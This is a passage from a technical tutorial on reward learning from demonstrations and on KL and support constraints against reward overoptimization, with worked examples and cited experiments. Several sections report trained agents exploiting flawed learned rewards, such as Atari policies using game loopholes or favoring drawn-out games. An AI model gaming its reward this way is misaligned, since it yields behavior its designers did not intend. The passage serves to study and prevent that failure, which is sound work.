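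Changing the reward while keeping the same data can provide stronger evidence that the reward affects the policy. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole attached, then trained policies on three sets of preferences. In runs of 200 steps, one policy kept the pole balanced for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. Another spun the pole clockwise for 128 steps, compared with 71, and the third spun it counterclockwise for 190, compared with 72. An uninformative reward could not have produced all three behaviors from the same recordings. Recordings of a single skilled demonstrator rarely contain enough variety for this test.

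## How far can the policy improve on a flawed demonstrator, and what does the constraint cost?

A constraint that keeps a policy near the demonstrator also limits how much the policy can improve, even if the learned reward is perfect.

### The ceiling under a KL budget

The tilting formula already contains this limit. No policy's KL-penalized reward can exceed $\beta\log Z_\beta$. This holds for any reward, including the true reward $R$, so for a policy with a KL of at most $K$ from the reference,

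$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\ \le\ \beta K+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big].$$

Now suppose the true reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference with parameter $\sigma$, which means that its upper tail is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda(R-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R])}\big]\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every }\lambda>0.$$

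Setting $\lambda=1/\beta$ limits the gain over the reference to $\beta K+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. This is true for every $\beta$, so we can pick the one that gives the tightest limit, $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$. Both terms then equal half of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R]\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Suppose a driver's trip scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10. A policy can average at most 70 with a KL budget of 0.5, 80 with a budget of 2, and 100 with a budget of 8. Doubling the maximum gain takes four times the budget. When the scores are normal and the learned reward is perfect, exponential tilting achieves the maximum gain, and best-of-$n$ sampling comes close. With 100 samples, best-of-$n$ has a KL of about 3.6, which allows a gain of at most $2.69\sigma$, and the best of 100 normal draws averages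 $2.51\sigma$ above the mean.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound and notes that no algorithm can exceed it. The bound is higher only if the reference policy's reward has a heavier upper tail, so a policy can improve more on a demonstrator who is occasionally brilliant than on one who is steadily decent. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, when the tails are light, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. If the KL is penalized rather than capped, the gain minus the penalty is at most $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses this to find a penalty weight above which an agent whose reference earns a negative reward cannot bring its reward minus the penalty up to zero.

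When the learned reward is wrong, the policy improves much less than its KL from the demonstrator would allow. For the truck driver, $\sigma$ is 0.58 and a penalty of $\beta=2$ produces a KL of 0.035, so the largest possible gain is 0.15, but the policy gains 0.055.

### The ceiling under a support constraint

Under a support constraint, the ceiling is instead the true return of the best policy that uses only actions the demonstrator takes with probability above a threshold. For example, in a task with ten separate decisions, the demonstrator might take an excellent action worth 1 in each decision 1% of the time and otherwise earn nothing, for an average total of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.005, a support-constrained policy can take the excellent action every time and earn 10. That policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator is about 46. With a KL budget of 5, the most any policy can earn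 on average is about 2.2.

$\sigma$ can be larger than the standard deviation, as it is in this example. The demonstrator's total has a standard deviation of 0.31, but the correct $\sigma$ is about 1.03, because rare successes make the upper tail heavier than that of a normal curve with the same standard deviation. Using 0.31 as $\sigma$ would give a maximum gain of 1.0, which is less than half of what is possible, while the correct $\sigma$ gives a ceiling of 3.3.

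### A reward under which the demonstrator is optimal

A ceiling says how much improvement is possible, but the learned reward has to point toward it. If the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal under $\hat R$, then by definition

$$J(\pi,\hat R)\le J(\pi_E,\hat R)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

A policy that is truly better than the demonstrator therefore scores the same or worse on the learned reward, so optimizing harder or loosening the constraint cannot help find it. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the difference between a reward that justifies the demonstrations and one that explains why some are better than others.

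Because the noisily rational model allows for mistakes, it does give one direction, toward the demonstrator's more common actions. That direction is wrong for the truck driver, as it was with the coherent reward.

To improve in any other way, the learner needs a source of contrast: a ranking, a second dataset, differences between demonstrators, or a reward network that generalizes a preference from other decisions. A learner can outperform its demonstrator in four main ways, and the constraints affect each one differently.

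| Way past the demonstrator | KL penalty | Support constraint | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing random slips | Costs little | Allows it | Slips that are rarer than the right action |
| Joining parts of different trajectories | Adds a cost at each switch | Allows it | Correct rewards for the parts |
| Favoring the better demonstrator | Costs more the rarer that person's data | Allows it | A sign of who is better |
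| Extrapolating along a ranking | Allows it only within the budget | Forbids actions nobody demonstrated | A ranking, and a reward that generalizes |

### Removing random slips

Suppose a demonstrator makes 100 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, losing 1 unit of reward per error. A policy that makes no errors gains 5 units over the demonstrator. Its KL from the demonstrator is $\log(1/0.95)$, or about 0.05, per decision and 5.1 in total. If the demonstrator were wrong 95% of the time, the same KL per decision would remove only a small share of the errors, because taking the right action every time would require a KL of 3.0 per decision.

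Removing slips may not require a reward, because a clone that always takes the most likely action makes none of them. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, say that a clone usually matches the demonstrator's average performance at best, but may do slightly better if the mistakes are spread roughly uniformly at random. The clone still copies habitual mistakes, such as always following too closely.

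### Joining good parts of different trajectories

Two drivers cross a city with a bridge halfway. The first takes a highway to the bridge in 10 minutes, then back streets for 30. The second takes back streets to the bridge in 30 minutes, then a highway for 10. Both trips take 40 minutes. Joining the first driver's route to the bridge with the second driver's route from it gives a 20-minute trip that isn't in the recorded data.

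A critic can find this trip if the reward is minus the travel time. From the bridge, the best recorded continuation is worth −10. Taking the highway to the bridge is therefore worth $-10-10=-20$, while taking the back streets is worth $-30-10=-40$, so the policy takes the highway on both legs. A support constraint on actions allows this because each leg appears in the data. A clone that sees only the current location already makes the 20-minute trip a quarter of the time, so the policy's KL from the clone is $\log 4\approx1.39$. Each further junction of this kind would add 0.69.

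Methods that weight or select whole trajectories cannot find the joined trip, because both recordings have the same return. Advantage-weighted regression with recorded returns improves only the part of the trip after the bridge. At the bridge, it gives more weight to the highway, which led to a return of −10 instead of −30. At the start, both choices have a recorded return of −40, so it weights them equally and the average trip takes 30 minutes.

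Nguyen and colleagues' policies, which take a desired return as an input, reached a similar limit near the best return in the dataset. In experiments that used true returns, the remedies described earlier raised average performance by 18% for one type of policy and 8% for another.

With a learned reward, joining parts of different trips works only if the reward is right about each part. The two trips tie when ranked, so the ranking gives no information about the individual legs. Fitting a model of a noisily rational demonstrator to the recordings doesn't help either, because the drivers chose each leg equally often.

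### Favoring the better of several demonstrators

If five people contribute equally to the data, a policy that copies only the best one has a KL from the reference of at most $\log5\approx1.6$ over an entire run, provided that the reference can infer from earlier actions which person is acting. A reference without memory mixes all five in every state, so the KL can reach 1.6 at every step where the best demonstrator does something the others never do.

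The harder problem is to tell which demonstrators are better without the true reward. Some methods assume that most of the demonstrations are good. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tested mixtures in which at least half of the demonstrations were suboptimal, with the suboptimal ones taken from an early version of a trained policy. It reports that one such method judged quality unreliably because of this assumption.

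Kim and colleagues learn a reward from demonstrators who all perform poorly but know different things. The engineer sets a limit on how far from optimal each demonstrator might be, and the algorithm keeps only rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Among these, it picks the reward that most favors the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy. The algorithm can learn from two specialists with equal total scores, whereas a ranking method needs one to be better.

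The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and supplied 100 trajectories. The measure was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the learned reward, so 0 means that this policy is also optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy reward, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. A constant reward would also score 0, so a low score alone doesn't prove that a reward is useful.

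Their language-model test avoids that weakness. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the maximum-entropy version and 50% for a constant reward. The maximum-entropy model did worse than guessing because it learned to favor the frequent errors. Both experiments evaluated the reward without training a constrained policy on it. The method also depends on declared limits that may be wrong.

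### Extrapolating along a ranking

T-REX, an algorithm by Brown, Goo and colleagues, learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It takes short pieces from two demonstrations and trains a network to give the piece from the better one a higher total reward. If the differences between bad and mediocre demonstrations keep raising the reward when taken further, a policy that optimizes this reward can surpass all the demonstrations.

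Twelve demonstrations per Atari game came from successive stages of a partly trained agent and were ranked by true score. A new policy then trained on the frozen learned reward for 50 million frames of live play, with no term to keep it near the demonstrations.

Brown, Goo and Niekum's D-REX doesn't need ranked demonstrations. It clones the demonstrator and makes the clone act at random for varying shares of the time. More randomness usually means worse play, so D-REX ranks the clone's play by noise level. It then proceeds like T-REX, again with live play and no constraint. D-REX used ten demonstrations per game, and these differed in quality from T-REX's.

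| Game | Best demonstration, T-REX | T-REX policy | Best demonstration, D-REX | D-REX policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

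T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games and on two simulated robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is from the best of three training runs, judged by the true score.

The failures are what we would expect from optimizing a wrong reward without a constraint. On Hero, the T-REX policy scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. On Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games without a clear winner. The huge Q\*bert scores are also a warning, because they came from tricks that happened to raise the true score. The T-REX policy found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, even though its learned reward predicted true scores poorly, and the D-REX policy exploited a known loophole in the game.

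T-REX tolerated some ranking errors, including about 15% of pairs in the wrong order on the one-legged robot. Paid workers who compared videos of the Atari demonstrations ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and with their rankings T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. With recordings of novice human players and a true ranking, it beat the best human in three of five games.

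D-REX also did better than a constant reward of 1 per step, a control for uninformative rewards, in every game except Pong. But its ranking cannot reveal a flaw that noise makes rarer. If the truck driver acts at random half of the time, staying behind the truck (A) falls from 70% to 52% of choices, while overtaking in a clear stretch (B) rises from 30% to 32% and overtaking on a blind bend (C) rises from 0.1% to 17%. From this decision alone, D-REX would learn that both kinds of overtaking are bad.

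The D-REX paper also proves when a policy is certain to beat its demonstrator. If $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, it is enough that

$$J(\pi^*,R)-J(\pi_E,R)\ >\ \epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ here is the total discounted reward of a run, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy's behavior is from the optimal policy's. The worse the demonstrator, the easier the condition is to meet. At $\gamma=0.99$, a largest error of 0.01 requires a demonstrator at least 2 points below the best. An error of 0.5 requires 100 points, which is the entire range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Nobody can check $\epsilon_{\max}$ from demonstrations, since it includes states the demonstrator never visited.

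A tight KL budget would probably have prevented the largest gains as well as the failures. T-REX raised the Breakout score from an average of 14.5 in the demonstrations to 221. If the demonstration scores had a $\sigma$ of 10, a gain that large would need a KL of at least 214 per game.

### A learned reward with an offline constraint

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) presents ORIL, a method that trains without live interaction. ORIL starts with a small set of good demonstrations and a larger set of recordings of unknown quality. It trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets and uses the classifier's output, between 0 and 1, as the reward.

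The larger set also contains some successes, which an ordinary classifier would learn to mark as failures. ORIL corrects for this by minimizing

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D_E}[-\log\hat R]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D_U}[-\log(1-\hat R)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D_E}[-\log(1-\hat R)],$$

where $\mathcal D_E$ holds the demonstrations, $\mathcal D_U$ the other recordings, and $\eta$ is the assumed share of success, set to 0.5. The last term subtracts the part of the penalty that falls on successes hidden in $\mathcal D_U$. ORIL then labels all the data and trains a policy by filtered cloning, copying a recorded action only if the critic values it above the policy's own choice. This keeps the policy close to recorded actions.

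On four tasks with a simulated robot arm, ORIL had 161 to 298 demonstrations among 8,000 recordings per task. Its returns were 20–100% higher than cloning's. The table shows two of the tasks, where the highest possible return is 400.

| Task | Cloning demonstrations | Cloning everything | ORIL | Same algorithm, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 181 | 103 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 129 | 210 | 257 | 300 |

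Żołna and colleagues also tried a learned reward with an offline actor-critic algorithm that lacked the filtered cloning, and its returns were close to zero, so the constraint, or something else in ORIL's offline algorithm, was essential. ORIL also withstood bad data better than cloning everything did. When they doubled a walking robot's dataset by adding poor recordings, ORIL's score went from 829 to 836, while cloning's fell from 396 to 248.

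These gains are relative to cloning. ORIL at best reached about the level of the demonstrations, which were successful or high-scoring recordings that the researchers had selected using the true reward. The strongest evidence that a policy can surpass its demonstrator therefore comes from unconstrained policies with live interaction, while the constrained, fully offline method mainly shows better use of mixed data.

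### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

If a constrained policy cannot surpass the demonstrator, simple cloning may be the better choice. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares cloning with offline reinforcement learning that uses true rewards. The analysis depends on a coverage number $C^*$, which bounds how many times as often the optimal policy visits any state-action pair as the data do. If the data come from the optimal policy, $C^*$ is 1. For the truck driver it is 3.3, because the best policy always overtakes in a clear stretch and the driver does so 29.9% of the time.

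With $N$ recorded steps, $|\mathcal S|$ states, an effective horizon of $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ and a total return of at most 1, the shortfalls from the optimal policy are at most about

$$\text{cloning: }\ \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|\mathcal S|H}{N},\qquad\text{offline RL: }\ \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. More data shrink every term except the first one for cloning, which is the price of copying a flawed demonstrator. If $C^*$ is exactly 1, that term vanishes, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can improve on cloning's rate in the worst case.

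Even with near-perfect demonstrations, offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning when only a few states are critical. In an open room, many directions lead to the door, and only the doorway requires a precise action. Rewards are enough to identify a good direction, while cloning tries to copy the demonstrator's exact choice everywhere. Noisy demonstrations can help offline reinforcement learning even more, because they show how to recover from mistakes. If they cover the optimal policy's behavior well enough, the worst-case shortfall grows with the horizon $H$ only as $\sqrt H$, instead of linearly.

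Experiments with a simulated robot arm support this. All three columns use the same amount of data, and the offline algorithm is conservative Q-learning (CQL).

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Kumar and colleagues had to tune CQL to get these results on expert data, though they did so without running the policies. Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. Cloning also did better on a door-opening task with human demonstrations, scoring 86.3% to CQL's 79.1%.

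To see what carries over to a learned reward, split the shortfall of the trained policy $\hat\pi$:

$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi^*,R)-J(\hat\pi,R)={}&\big[J(\pi^*,\hat R)-J(\hat\pi,\hat R)\big]\\&+\big[J(\pi^*,R)-J(\pi^*,\hat R)\big]+\big[J(\hat\pi,\hat R)-J(\hat\pi,R)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The top line is how much less learned reward $\hat\pi$ earns than $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for the true reward. The theory still bounds this shortfall if the data cover $\pi^*$. The bottom line adds how much the learned reward underrates $\pi^*$ and how much it overrates $\hat\pi$. More recordings don't necessarily reduce either error.

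The benefit of noisy data is the least certain to carry over to a learned reward. In the robot experiments, the true reward showed which attempts had failed. An algorithm that infers a reward from the same recordings and treats them all as demonstrations would use the failures as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. ORIL is safer here because it keeps the good demonstrations separate from the rest of the data.

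### The three parts of the cost

The total cost of a constrained policy is its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy $\pi^*$. Let $\pi_A$ be the best policy that uses only actions the constraint does not forbid outright, and let $\pi_C$ be the best policy that satisfies the whole constraint. Measuring everything by the true reward,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_A)}_{\text{good behavior ruled out}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_A)-J(\pi_C)}_{\text{flaws inherited}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_C)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{reward error}}.$$

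Inherited flaws are bad or mediocre actions that the policy must keep taking to stay close to the demonstrator. Reward error is the loss from optimizing $\hat R$ instead of $R$ under the same constraint. In practice, it also includes any loss from training failures.

For the truck driver we can calculate all three. For the KL penalties, the table treats the trained policy's own KL as the budget.

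| Constraint | Good behavior ruled out | Flaws inherited | Reward error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the driver | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=5$ | 0 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=2$ | 0 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 0 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 6.19 | 6.19 |
| Support threshold 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
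| Support threshold 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support threshold 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Loosening the KL penalty reduces the regret inherited from the driver's flaws but adds regret from errors in the learned reward. Going from $\beta=5$ to $\beta=2$ removes 0.08 of inherited regret and adds 0.06 from reward error, which slightly reduces total regret. Going on to $\beta=1$ removes another 0.19 but adds 0.40, so total regret rises. Even at the best penalty strength, most of the regret comes from the driver's habit of staying behind the truck.

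Lowering a support threshold rules out less behavior but exposes the policy to more error in the learned reward. In this example, some threshold gives zero regret because the driver takes the good action far more often than the disastrous one. If the driver overtook on a clear stretch as rarely as on a blind bend, every threshold would either forbid both or allow both.

Suppose there were also a side road with a reward of 3 that the driver never took. The best possible reward would rise from 2 to 3, adding 1 to the regret in every row. No KL budget measured from the driver would let the policy take that road. A loose budget measured from a clone of the driver might, but it could also allow the clone's errors.

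The ORIL experiments allow a rough version of this calculation for a real learning system. On the Slide task, the same algorithm with the same data earned 312 with the true reward and 214 with the learned one, so errors in the reward lowered the return by about 98. The maximum return is 400, so the constraint, the data and imperfect training together lowered it by at most 88. For stacking, the loss was about 43 from reward errors and at most 100 from everything else. In each task, a looser constraint might have recovered some of the loss from these other causes, at the risk of increasing the loss from reward errors. How much of the attainable gain a constraint allows depends heavily on the task, as it did in the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested.

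## How can the strength be chosen without the true reward or trial runs?

In the truck example, a KL penalty of $\beta=2$ improves on the driver and a penalty of $\beta=0.5$ leads to disaster, but it took the true rewards to find that out. An engineer normally has only the recordings, the learned reward and some policies trained at different strengths. Suppose nobody knows the true reward for overtaking on the blind bend (C), and consider three possibilities:

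| True reward of C | Best KL penalty |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| −10 | $\beta\approx2.05$ |
| −60 | Infinite, which copies the driver |

The recordings and the learned reward are the same in all three cases, so no rule based only on them can give a good strength in every case. A usable rule also needs either information about the true reward or an assumption about where the learned reward is wrong.

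### Validation on the learned reward

Engineers usually choose a setting by comparing scores on held-out data. If the score is the learned reward, the comparison always favors the weaker constraint. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy for a penalty weight $\beta_1$ and $\pi_2$ the best for a larger weight $\beta_2$, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be their distances from the reference. Each policy is optimal for its own weight, so

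$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi_1,\hat R)-\beta_1D_1&\ge J(\pi_2,\hat R)-\beta_1D_2,\\ J(\pi_2,\hat R)-\beta_2D_2&\ge J(\pi_1,\hat R)-\beta_2D_1.\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two lines gives $(\beta_2-\beta_1)(D_1-D_2)\ge0$, so $D_1\ge D_2$. The top line then gives $J(\pi_1,\hat R)\ge J(\pi_2,\hat R)$. Both results hold for any measure of distance. Imperfect training can change the order, but the comparison then reflects training noise and still gives no information about the true reward.

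The same happens in practice with rewards learned from preferences. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing a fixed learned reward almost always raises it, even after the true reward starts to decline.

Held-out recordings favor the opposite extreme, because an exact copy of the demonstrator scores highest when policies are scored on how well they predict the demonstrator's actions. Mixing the two scores doesn't help, since someone has to choose the weights, which is the same problem as choosing the strength.

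### Estimating returns from the recordings

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform from recordings of another policy. The simplest version reweights recorded rewards. If the driver took an action with probability $\pi_E(a)$ and the new policy takes it with probability $\pi(a)$, each recorded reward counts $\pi(a)/\pi_E(a)$ times. The average is correct in expectation:

$$\sum_a\pi_E(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_E(a)}\,\hat R(a)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\hat R(a).$$

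However, the result is an estimate of the policy's return under the learned reward. For the policy at $\beta=0.25$, the estimate approaches 4.99 as the recordings accumulate, while the true return is −9.98. More data make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the gap between the learned and true returns.

Labeling the recordings with true rewards fixes this only if they include C, and a thousand recorded decisions often don't. A common version of the method divides by the total weight to reduce noise. If the data contain no C, this version estimates the return of the $\beta=0.25$ policy at about 1.96, even with perfect labels, because the estimate reflects only the policy's choices between staying behind (A) and overtaking in a clear stretch (B).

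### Offline policy selection

Researchers have studied how to choose among trained policies without running them, but mostly with datasets that include the true rewards. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies per task, varying the algorithm, network size, learning rate and training length. The tasks included moving objects with a simulated robot arm and steering a 56-joint humanoid using camera images.

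They re-estimated each policy's value with fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which keeps the policy fixed and trains a new critic toward

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')].$$

Researchers ranked policies by the average of $Q$ at the starting states, then ran each policy for 100 episodes to check the ranking. For policies trained by cloning or weighted cloning, the rank correlation with actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks. The five highest-ranked policies usually included one close to the best.

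The ranking was much worse for D4PG, an algorithm that optimizes the critic with nothing to hold the policy near the data. On the humanoid tasks, the critics from training overestimated D4PG's policies, ranking them best when they were the worst. FQE reduced the overestimates but still ranked those policies inaccurately. Offline selection is therefore least reliable among policies whose constraint may be too weak, which is where an engineer most needs it. The weighted-cloning algorithm also had only two temperatures, 0.1 and 10, so the high correlations are weak evidence that offline selection can distinguish small differences in constraint strength.

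FQE has its own settings, and Paine and colleagues leave open how to choose them. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this by comparing value functions that training has already produced, so the selection step adds no new settings. Aviral Kumar and colleagues proposed a workflow for conservative Q-learning in 2021 that tracks the average estimated value of recorded actions during training. If the average rises and then falls, the algorithm is probably overfitting, and the engineer keeps a policy from near the peak. Both methods assume the recorded rewards are correct.

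| Selection score | Needs a trusted reward? | What it favors if the reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Value from FQE | Yes | Exploitation of the learned reward |
| Value functions from training | Yes | Value functions consistent with the wrong reward |
| Average value of recorded actions | Yes | A stopping point for the wrong task |
| Closeness to recorded actions | No | The cloned policy, whatever the reward |

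*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) tested the bottom score in the table, along with FQE and others, on simulated industrial control, building energy management and stock trading. Closeness to the recorded actions often worked reasonably well, but no method was best everywhere, and choosing at random sometimes beat them all.

Offline selection can still help with a learned reward if it is used only for settings other than the constraint strength. At a fixed strength, an engineer can use FQE to compare learning rates or network sizes by the penalized objective, $J(\pi,\hat R)-\beta D$. This helps find the policy that maximizes the objective, but it can't show whether the objective is a good one.

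### How many trial runs do published results depend on?

Published settings are an obvious place to start, though many come from trial runs. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most papers on offline reinforcement learning simply report their best settings.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov used published results for a one-legged robot to calculate the return an engineer could expect after picking some settings at random, running the resulting policies and keeping the best. The table compares plain cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ).

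| Policies tried | Cloning | CQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 | 1,325 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 | 1,605 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 | 1,742 |
| 4 | – | 2,161 | 1,826 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 | 1,986 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 | – |

Cloning had only three settings to try. A paper that reported only each method's best result would show CQL 653 points ahead of cloning, but cloning was ahead for anyone who could test at most four policies. An engineer who can't run any trials is at best in the situation shown in the top row.

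That row is still an average over settings that researchers thought were worth trying on tasks with correct rewards. A badly chosen setting can do much more damage when the reward is learned.

### Fixed defaults

A default strength is more likely to transfer if it doesn't depend on the reward's units or offset. TD3+BC's default does depend on the offset. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation $\sigma_{\hat R}$ under the reference policy avoids both dependencies.

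The full results of Laidlaw and colleagues allow a test of such a default. They tried the same seven multiples of $\sigma_{\hat R}$ as weights for a chi-squared occupancy penalty in four environments. These are the median true rewards for the penalty on state-action pairs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Weight divided by $\sigma_{\hat R}$ | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato gridworld |
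|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93 | 9.04 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55 | 9.16 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −48 | 9.17 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −51 | 8.61 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113 | 7.99 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −73 | 5.86 |

A weight of 0.2 was the best of the seven in three environments and slightly better than the reference in the fourth, the pandemic simulator. An engineer who tuned the weight on the other three tasks and used 0.2 in the simulator would have avoided exploitation but gained almost nothing. A weight of 0.1 also had a better median result than the reference in all four environments, but its traffic results varied enormously between seeds.

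This is encouraging evidence for a normalized default, although it comes from four simulators with hand-written rewards. The default did not carry over to the language model, where the best chi-squared weight was about 0.001 in the same units and the true reward fell below the reference somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. The weights are only roughly comparable, because the language-model code penalized the divergence rather than its square root. For a reward inferred from demonstrations, $\sigma_{\hat R}$ also depends on the part of the reward that the recordings leave undetermined.

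### Budgets and adaptive penalties

A divergence budget avoids the problem of units. Suppose the learned reward for C were 50 instead of 5. With a fixed penalty of $\beta=2.05$, the best choice when the reward was 5, the truck driver's policy would take C almost every time and earn about −10. With a KL budget of 0.033, which allows the same movement as that penalty did when the reward was 5, the policy would earn 1.12. This is below the driver's 1.288 because the policy now uses most of its budget to move toward C, but the loss is far smaller than with the fixed penalty.

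Cohen and colleagues found a fixed penalty hard to tune. An adaptive penalty that rises whenever the policy exceeds the budget can still let it overshoot. They prevented this by building the limit into the policy network, which takes the budget as an input and cannot exceed it. They also raised the budget gradually during training.

The budget still has to be chosen. It makes the size of the deviation predictable but doesn't show how large a deviation is safe, and their trained teacher did worse than the starting model at both budgets they tried.

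### Estimating the correlation from labels

The occupancy theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues suggests the weight

$$\lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the reference policy's behavior. An engineer could estimate $r$ by asking experts to score a sample of recorded decisions. This needs a trusted reward only for the sample, and no trial runs.

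Rare actions make the estimate fragile. Suppose experts label 1,000 of the truck driver's decisions, with the proportions of A and B close to their averages:

| Times C appears | Estimated $r$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The true value is 0.61, so a sample with one C gives the right weight. But if the sample has no C, the labels match the learned reward perfectly, the formula gives no penalty, and the policy always takes C. A sample would need about 3,000 labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one C.

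A support threshold can close this gap. An action with probability $3/n$ has about a 95% chance of appearing among $n$ labeled decisions. If the policy may not use rarer actions, it mostly stays with actions the experts have had a chance to judge. With 1,000 labels the threshold is 0.003, which excludes C and leaves B, so the policy earns 2. In tasks with continuous states, the threshold relies on the clone's probabilities, and the experts have to judge similar situations instead of identical ones.

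The formula also depends on how well the experts' scores reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can fail to do this, for example when labelers choose options that only appear to match their intent. Their experiments leave out this source of error. If the learned reward shares the labelers' mistakes, the estimated $r$ will be too high.

### Stopping when reward models disagree

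Another approach is to train several reward models and loosen the constraint only while they agree. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists early-stopping indicators among the defenses against overoptimization. In the truck example, suppose one model correctly assigns C a reward of −10. If the engineer stops when any model ranks the new policy below the driver, loosening ends at $\beta\approx1.26$, exactly where the true reward drops below the driver's.

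If the models instead assign C values of 3, 4 and 5, always taking C beats driving like the driver under every model, so the rule never stops the policy. Dai and colleagues warn that all members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes outside their training data. This is especially likely for reward networks trained on the same recordings, because their data has the same gaps. Training on different demonstrators or different kinds of human feedback would provide a more independent check.

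Two networks trained on the same demonstrations can also give quite different rewards at individual steps when nothing is wrong, because they may distribute the same total differently over a run. An engineer should therefore compare each network's estimate of how much better the policy is than the reference, $J(\pi,\hat R_k)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\hat R_k)$, instead of raw rewards. The part of the reward that the demonstrations leave undetermined cancels from this difference if both policies start from the same states.

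### Penalizing only uncertain samples

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues for training image generators, applies a KL penalty only where reward models disagree. For each image $x$ in a batch, it calculates

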